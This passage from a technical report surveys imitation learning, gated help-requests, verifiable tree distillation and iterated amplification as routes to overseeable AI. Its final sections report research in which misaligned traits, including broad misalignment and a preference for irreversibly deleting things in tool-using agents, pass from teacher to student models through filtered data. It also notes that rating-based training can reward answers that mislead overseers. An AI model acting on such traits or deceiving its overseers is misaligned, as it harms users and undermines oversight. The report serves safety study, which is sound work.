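3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
4. Take each action with that probability, and use the remaining probability to let the teacher choose.

If one top model gives left 70% and right 30%, and another gives each 50%, the student goes left with probability 50%, right with 30%, and asks the teacher with 20%. If all the top models agree exactly, it doesn't ask.

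Let q_t be the probability of asking at decision t, A the number of actions and w the starting weight of the true model. Then

expected sum of q_t³ over all decisions ≤ S, where S = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite over infinitely many decisions, so the probability of asking must fall towards zero. The total number of questions can keep growing, but the bound implies that the expected number in the first t decisions is at most t^(2/3) × S^(1/3). With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, S is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the bound allows the student to ask at every decision until t reaches S.

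The student asked far fewer questions in a toy example. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, a job normally done by an agent, using about half a million models of that agent. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of its recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, S for this example is above 10⁵⁰.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

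The true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% with the numbers above. As long as it does, the probability that the student itself picks an action is never higher than the teacher's probability of picking it. The student asks the teacher with probability q_t, so each action is at most 1 + q_t times as likely overall as under the teacher alone. Over a sequence of decisions, these factors multiply to at most e raised to the sum of the q_t. If that sum is at most 3, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the teacher has at most about a 20-in-a-million chance under the student.

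Cohen and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't require knowing this sum. If an event within the first t decisions has probability p under the teacher, its probability under the student is at most roughly

t² × S / [log(t² × S / p)]³

leaving out smaller terms. This goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With t = 1,000 and the same S as before, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power of minus seven million. The formula also excludes cases where the true model drops out of the top set. In the example, that can happen with probability 1%, which is far too high for anyone worried about rare catastrophes. Making α ten times smaller reduces it to 0.1% but makes S a thousand times larger.

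### If no model is right

These results assume that the true model is in the set. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, and suggest only that if the best approximation rarely causes a bad event, the student will plausibly also do so rarely.

If the true model is not among the candidates, Bayes' rule can concentrate the weight on whichever wrong model best fits the teacher's answers. Once that model is the only one in the top set, no predictions can conflict, so the student stops asking. For example, suppose a police officer is signalling cars to stop at a green light, but none of the models takes account of hand signals. They all predict that the teacher will drive on, so the student drives on without asking and never gets the answer that would reveal the mistake.

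The method in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also requires a model class that contains the true model, but it allows for noisy answers. The student asks the teacher when its preference between the two most likely actions is weak compared with its uncertainty. For example, if it gives left a 60% probability and right 40%, it asks the teacher when other models that fit the past answers could move these figures by about ten points. The number of questions depends on how complex the class is and how often the teacher is nearly undecided.

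*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) has the student ask for help in states unlike any it has met before, and assumes that what the student learns in one state carries over to similar ones. It allows for a suboptimal teacher and permanent mistakes. Both the share of decisions at which the student asks and its average loss relative to the teacher go to zero over time, but the loss shrinks slowly when states have many dimensions. After a million decisions, ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss is 3% of its starting value with one dimension and 53% with ten.

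In these results, questions become rare because the student eventually learns the answers. If a student is too weak to learn them, a reliable gate will keep triggering questions, so the teacher must remain available for as long as the student is in use.

### Gates for DAgger

Several variants of DAgger use triggers that are easier to implement with neural networks. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the student's steering differs from the teacher's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. When it predicts a larger difference, the teacher drives and the algorithm adds the state to the training data. In a racing simulator, a cloned student completed all its laps when this network controlled the switch to the teacher. The teacher drove 7.1% of the time on empty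 tracks and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the student drove perfectly on its own.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a person decide when to take over from the student. The person takes control when the student gets into danger and returns control once the car is safe, but has to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that people give poor labels when they steer without feeling the car respond, as ordinary DAgger often requires.

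*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains several copies of the student and calls the teacher when their actions differ widely, which suggests an unfamiliar state. It also calls the teacher when another network predicts that the student is unlikely to finish the task. This second trigger covers familiar but difficult moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg. After training with both triggers, the student completed that task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either trigger was removed.

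*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a more recent method, AIM, which learns when a teacher would step in. AIM trains a network to give low scores to the teacher's actions and high scores to student actions that clearly differ from them. Training also passes high scores back to earlier states, so that the student can call the teacher before making a mistake. As the student improves, its scores fall and it calls the teacher less often.

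The table shows the share of decisions the teacher made during training and how often the student succeeded alone afterward. The driving test also included Ensemble-DAgger, which relies only on differences between copies of the student.

| Method | Ring and peg: teacher's share | Ring and peg: success | Driving: teacher's share | Driving: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 18% | 24% | Not tested | Not tested |
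| HG-DAgger | 17% | 57% | 45% | 61% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Not tested | Not tested | 55% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 42% | 73% | 21% | 58% |
| AIM | Not tested | Not tested | 24% | 82% |

ThriftyDAgger did best in its developers' test and worst in Cai and colleagues' test, so the ranking may depend on the task and the tuning. The driving test used a trained network as the teacher, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the requests.

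### Confident mistakes

A gate based on the student's own uncertainty fails when the student is confident and wrong. In a driving example from Cai and colleagues, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The teacher judged that it had to intervene, but the copies of the student largely agreed, so the gate did not call for help. On a later curve, the gate called for help although the student was driving correctly.

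Low uncertainty still indicates a lower risk of collision, but doesn't rule one out. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues found that the student collided about once per 1,650 metres when it started in states where its copies mostly agreed, and about once per 130 metres when it started elsewhere.

The problem is worse for a student with too little capacity. The copies differ mainly because each learns from a different finite sample of the data. As the data grows, they converge, but they can converge on the same wrong action. If the student's network can't represent a sharp bend, for example, every copy may cut the corner in the same way. The gate then triggers less often as data is added, even though the student hasn't improved.

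A gate trained on the teacher's answers, as in SafeDAgger and AIM, can learn that the student cuts sharp corners even when all the student's copies agree. Zhang and Cho also argue that recognising a difficult situation can be easier than acting well in it, so a small network may be an adequate gate for a student of the same size. But the gate needs examples of the student's mistakes, and if it receives only the student's inputs, it can't detect a danger missing from them.

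### Handing over 5% of decisions

Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher at 20 of the 1,000 decisions in an episode, each disagreement loses at most u = 2, and the gate hands over 50 decisions. If handing over doesn't change how often the student would err, the results are:

| Gate | Errors caught | Errors left | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Random | 1 | 19 | 38 |
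| Student's own uncertainty, with mostly confident errors | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Well trained on the teacher's answers | 18 | 2 | 4 |

The teacher's time also depends on how the 50 decisions are grouped. Hoque and colleagues measure it as

teacher's time = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching control there and back, and I is the number of decisions the teacher makes per handover. If L is equivalent to ten decisions, five handovers of ten decisions take 100 units of time, or 10% of the episode. Fifty handovers of one decision take 550 units, or 55%. Longer handovers save time but catch as many errors only if the errors occur close together. A person who has to watch for mistakes spends the whole episode on it.

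In the ring-and-peg task, SafeDAgger called the teacher 3.9 times per successful training episode for a total of 20 actions, while ThriftyDAgger called 0.9 times for a total of 44. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the teacher's time if switching takes longer than about eight actions. When ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger.

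To find out which row of the first table applies, the developer needs more than the handover rate and can ask the teacher about a random sample of the decisions that the student made without help. If the teacher disagrees with 4 out of 1,000 sampled decisions, the rate of missed errors is probably between 0.1% and 1%. For an episode with 950 unaided decisions and u = 2, the upper bound on the loss is then between about 2 and 19.

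## Distilling a capable agent into one that people can oversee

A student that hands difficult decisions to its teacher still acts alone the rest of the time, and someone has to judge whether that is safe. One proposal is to choose a student that people can check even if nobody can check the teacher. The developer trains a capable agent by whatever method works best, copies its behaviour into a system that is easier to oversee, and deploys only the copy.

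### What "overseeable" can mean

| Meaning | What an overseer can do | Effect on the policy class Π |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough to verify formally | Have a program prove that a property holds in every state the proof covers | Only simple structures, such as decision trees or very small networks |
| Built from readable rules | Follow the reasons for a decision | Few rules, over inputs that people understand |
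| Limited in capability | Rely on the student being unable to do certain things, such as deceive an audit | Smaller networks, or networks without certain knowledge or tools |
| Trained step by step under a trusted overseer | Check the training signal as the student improves | Possibly none, because the restriction applies to the training process |

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests on its inputs, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the left. Each series ends in a leaf, which specifies the action. Each test and each leaf is a node. A program can verify a large tree that no person could read. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes chooses an action after only nine tests, but a person has to read all 1,023 nodes to know everything it might do.

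Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured these two kinds of readability separately, by the time a policy takes to compute one action and by the size of the whole policy written out as a program. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but small networks were sometimes more compact than trees with a similar number of parameters.

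The first two meanings limit how closely the student can copy its teacher. *SPOT* (2025) points out that a small tree will struggle to imitate a policy that is too complex for it. When the student is meant to have limited capability, some failure to copy is the aim. If the teacher can deceive an audit and the developer wants a student that can't, a theorem that the student matches its teacher in every respect would be evidence against the student's safety.

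### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that copies a neural network into a decision tree and is the clearest case of a verifiable student. VIPER adds the teacher's action values to DAgger, because plain DAgger counts all disagreements with the teacher equally.

VIPER works as follows.

1. Run the teacher for a few episodes and record its action in each state.
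2. Give each state the weight V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a), using the teacher's values. This is the most that one wrong action there could lose if the teacher then took over.
3. Draw a new training set from the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the new tree, have the teacher label the states it visits, add them to the data and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in validation.

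If a wrong action can lose 20 units of reward in one state and 0.01 in another, the first state appears 2,000 times as often in the new training set. A small decision tree trained on this set therefore uses its few splits mainly for the states where mistakes lose the most reward.

For the underlying method, Q-DAgger, the guarantee for the best student in the run is

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ H × ε_N + O(1)

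where ε_N is now the average of weight times disagreement for the best policy in hindsight. DAgger's bound multiplies every disagreement by u, the largest loss in any state, while this one uses each state's own largest loss. It can still overstate the damage. Beside a cliff, a student that chooses a different but equally safe action counts as if it had driven over the edge.

The theorem assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover VIPER itself. Bastani and colleagues therefore use retraining on all the data as a heuristic. When a teacher has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the teacher's action probabilities, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores.

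### What the trees achieved and what was proved

| Task | Nodes | Tree's return | Maximum or teacher's return | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | 200 | 200 | The system settles at its goal from any nearby start |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes don't alter the action, at five states |
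| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

In toy Pong, a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The ball and the paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so linear equations describe each step under the tree's control. The ball starts in the upper half and has to return there within 40 steps. If it does so from every permitted start, it will keep returning, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. The program Z3 searches for a start from which the ball fails to return.

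Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had averaged the maximum score over 50 games. The neural teacher didn't fail in this case, so the fault was specific to the tree. Bastani and colleagues fixed it in two separate ways, by adding a question at the top of the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 then proved, in under five seconds, that neither repaired system ever loses.

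The other proofs are narrower. Both cart-pole results use approximations of the physics. The Atari result doesn't show that the tree always wins, because the researchers had no model of how the game responds.

Weighting the states made verification easier. To play Atari Pong perfectly, plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. Each robustness check took 36 to 40 seconds on DAgger's tree and under 3 seconds on VIPER's. For a neural network with the same inputs, four checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and a fifth didn't finish within an hour.

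The smaller tree also comes from a much smaller policy class. With seven inputs, 1,000 possible thresholds for each and three actions, log|Π| is about 4,300 for trees of 769 nodes and 45,000 for trees of 7,967. Under bounds that depend on log|Π|, learning from the smaller class therefore takes about a tenth as much data, provided that the class contains a good enough student.

### How far the successors scale

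In *VESPA* (2026), König, Marton and colleagues examined how much a 10-step proof misses. They trained cart-pole trees with VIPER and with a method that learns trees directly from rewards, then chose three from each method that had nearly perfect returns. All six passed verification for 10 steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. One VIPER tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

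The proposed remedy, VESPA, traces each failure found by the verifier back to earlier states and trains the tree from those states. On cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, and no tree was verified for all 200 steps. The average return also fell from 496 to 423. On a simpler task, driving a car out of a valley, VESPA produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the extra training didn't use the failures.

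In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied neural network policies for teams of drones into decision trees with about 1,800 questions each. The drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other messages. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions when given hand-designed features, but only 78.2% when given the raw inputs. A model checker found that 16 of 18 properties held for five drones, including the requirement that the collision probability stay within 1% (it was 0.3%). Checking took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

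These trees stand in for the networks that would still fly the drones, so the result is weaker than a proof about a tree that is itself in control. Farooq and Iqbal's transfer theorem adds the number of steps times the disagreement rate to the collision probability. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this term alone is 4.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In simulation the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, which is reassuring but isn't a proof. The checker's model of the other drones also comes from simulated runs.

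The number and type of inputs also limit distillation. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into roughly 40,000 small students. Some could play Pong from 20 input numbers, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies tree distillation to traffic signals at seven intersections, which is a realistic problem but still has structured inputs.

No comparable method exists for a general language-model agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that checking such agents' plans becomes intractable as the plans and their vocabulary grow. Instead, one system it covers enforces rules about sequences of actions while the model writes, which raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%. These rules restrict a large model in specified ways but don't make the rest of its behaviour easier to check.

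### Iterated distillation and amplification

For tasks too broad for a tree, Paul Christiano proposed making the training process trustworthy instead. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of this plan that repeats two steps.

1. **Amplification.** A person receives a hard question, divides it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current fast model and combines the answers.
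2. **Distillation.** A new fast model learns to give the combined answer directly.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a large program is safe to install. They might ask one copy of the current model what each file does, another which files use the network, and a third whether those uses match the program's purpose. The next model learns to answer the whole question directly, and the person can then use copies of it for harder questions. The hope is that a person helped by many copies always understands more than the model in training, and can therefore supervise it.

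In each round, a fast student copies a slower and stronger teacher, which is the problem this report studies. If every answer draws on ten helpers, a model after six rounds stands in for a million consultations. The model may be unable to represent its teacher, and the error floor can rise from round to round. The training questions also have to include the ones that overseers ask their helpers, for the same reason that DAgger labels the states the student visits.

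Let ε be the probability that distillation makes an answer wrong, and suppose that each overseer asks m questions and fails if any helper is wrong. The error after round k is then at most

e_k ≤ ε + m × e_(k−1)

If ε = 0.1%, the bounds are:

| Rounds | One helper | Three helpers | Three questions, each put to three independent copies that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
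| 5 | 0.5% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.7% | Over 100% (empty) | 0.1% |

Christiano suggested committees of this kind to make the process more reliable. The last column assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If they all lack the same ability, they will all give the same wrong answer. The middle column may be too pessimistic, since a careful overseer will notice some mistakes.

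The 2018 experiments tested the plan on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A short hand-written algorithm replaced the human overseer. The models learned to solve the problems with only a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. These tasks divide cleanly into parts, and the overseer made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show how errors accumulate when people supervise open-ended work.

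### Christiano's objection to mimicry

The distillation step could be pure imitation, but Christiano argued in *Against Mimicry* that this is risky when the student is less capable than its teacher. A perfect copy of a careful person would be about as safe as that person, but an imperfect copy might not be, because the student's closest imitation of a good plan can be a bad plan. For example, the robot follows its teacher onto a ledge and falls. A machine rewarded for results might instead have found its own way to do the task well.

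One reply is to change the teacher. In *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway*, Christiano suggested that the person could act in ways the machine can reproduce. Later robotics work followed the same idea by adapting a teacher to its student's limited view, which improved the students. This approach requires a teacher that knows, or can learn, what the student cannot do.

Another reply is to have the overseer rate the student's own answers and train the student to earn high ratings. The student can then use methods its teacher wouldn't, such as the detour around the ledge. But this training favours any answer the overseer rates highly, including one that misleads the overseer. Imitation puts less pressure on the student to find such answers. A developer could combine the two by using ratings only where imitation demonstrably fails.

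### Average loss and rare disasters

Most of the bounds so far limit an average, which can be small even when rare disasters occur. Suppose a teacher causes an accident in one run out of a million. A student copies it exactly in 99% of runs and causes the accident in the other 1%. The total variation distance between them is just under 0.01, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.01 allows this student, even though the student causes the accident 10,000 times as often as the teacher.

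If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee limits the loss in return to 0.01. Expected harm can still rise sharply, because the reward may not reflect how bad the accident is. If an accident does a million units of harm, the expected harm per run is 1 unit for the teacher and about 10,000 for the student.

The other distances in this report constrain rare events more tightly. Each value in the table guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01, and the last two columns give the resulting limit on the one-in-a-million accident.

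| Guarantee | Accident probability at most | Multiple of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 | 0.012% | 121 |
| Reverse KL of 0.0002 | 0.006% | 63 |

Guaranteeing distances this small takes many recordings. With a log term of 50, the theorem for log-loss cloning guarantees a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 after a million recordings. Keeping the accident rate to at most twice the teacher's would take about 580 million. Both figures assume that the class contains the teacher.

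A weak student usually can't get that close, because even rare errors add up over a long episode. Its safety has to rest on something else, such as a proof that the particular accident can't happen or a reliable gate that hands over control. With testing alone, it takes about three million accident-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one in a million.

A proof is also limited to the starting states, the number of steps and the model of the environment that someone specified. If the real cart has more friction than the model, the pole may fall even though the theorem about the model is still true.

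### Traits that pass from teacher to copy

A student guaranteed to match its teacher perfectly would also have the teacher's faults. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that removing every bad example from the training data can fail to prevent this. The full results appeared in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, researchers prompted a language model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made up of numbers and punctuation. A student model trained on 10,000 of these outputs named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt showed no such change.

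The same happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls. When the data consisted of correct, harmless-looking solutions to school math problems, the rate was about 8%.

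The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly disappeared otherwise. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share an initialisation. In open models, preferences for some animals didn't transfer, for unknown reasons. Showing a model the same data in its prompt instead of training on it didn't produce the effect.

A theorem explains why a shared start matters. Suppose a teacher takes one small training step away from the common starting point, and the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever. Then

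(change in the student's parameters) · (change in the teacher's parameters) ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, except in special cases where the product is zero. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem shows how a trait can pass to the student but doesn't predict how strongly.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested agents that use tools. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting things, had it do tasks that didn't require deletion, and discarded every record that mentioned a destructive action. They then trained a student on the remaining records. In a simulation that carried out the agents' commands, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained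 model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. A second language model that screened the filtered data found only one suspicious record in 1,200.

Some of the results extend to students of a different size. In single-step tests, a student with 3 billion parameters chose a destructive action first in 16.6% of cases after copying a teacher with 8 billion, compared with 3.6% before. The 16.6% is an average of three training runs, which gave 28.0%, 21.8% and 0%. The matched controls used the larger student. Meta also made the smaller model partly by pruning the larger one, so the two may be more alike than their sizes suggest. For a student from another model family, Qwen, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, again with large differences between runs.

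Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what transmitted the trait. The filter may have contributed, because it removed up to 84% of the biased teacher's records, and the selection of tasks that remained could contain information that no single record does. Students of a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase didn't inherit the habit, though that teacher had also learned it less strongly.

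### Is a weaker copy safer?

The case for a weaker copy is strongest when its weakness removes a specific danger. A decision tree that controls a paddle can't plan to deceive anyone, and a person or a program can examine all of it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* extends this reasoning to language models. The copy may also not learn a hidden habit that the teacher never shows in the training data, as with the trigger phrase.

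However, a weaker agent makes more mistakes, and even simple ones, such as deleting the wrong file, can do harm. The toy Pong tree had a fault that its teacher lacked, and the robot on the ledge falls because it is weaker. When the teacher is very strong, the capacity gap can make the copy even worse. Approval of the teacher also doesn't automatically carry over to the student, because a student trained on values, as in the work of Viano and colleagues, may earn the same return by visiting states the teacher never visited.

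Choosing a teacher that the student can copy well can also conflict with leaving the teacher's faults behind. Li and colleagues found that the most useful teacher for a small language model was a further-trained version of the same model, but hidden traits pass most reliably between models related in this way. Cloud and colleagues note that distilling a model to remove unwanted properties might fail when teacher and student share a similar base. On this evidence, an unrelated student is safer, but it may learn less from its teacher.

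Weakness alone is therefore a poor argument for safety. A weaker copy is safer when people can check it in a way they could not check the teacher, or when tests show that it lacks a particular dangerous ability. If neither is true, the developer has an agent that is less reliable than its teacher and may share its faults.

### Evidence for a claim of safe distillation

A developer who claims that a distilled agent is safe should supply the following.

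1. The meaning of "overseeable" that the claim relies on, and the check that the copy allows and the teacher didn't.
2. Confirmation that the system under review is the one in use. If the proof concerns a tree, the tree should make the decisions.
3. For each proof, the exact property, starting states, number of steps and model of the environment, with tests of how well that model matches reality.
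4. The student's error and return on its own states, and an estimate of the error that more data wouldn't remove.
5. For each disaster that matters, a separate limit on its probability. An average return or a small total variation distance isn't enough.
6. An audit of the teacher for unwanted behaviour, followed by the same tests on the student. These should include ambiguous tasks where a harmful action is possible but unnecessary.
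7. The base models of both systems, and results from several training runs and from a control student whose teacher lacks the trait in question.
8. For repeated distillation, a comparison of the final model with trusted answers to the original questions, since agreement with the previous round can conceal accumulated error.
9. If the student can call for help, the rate of errors among the decisions it made without calling.
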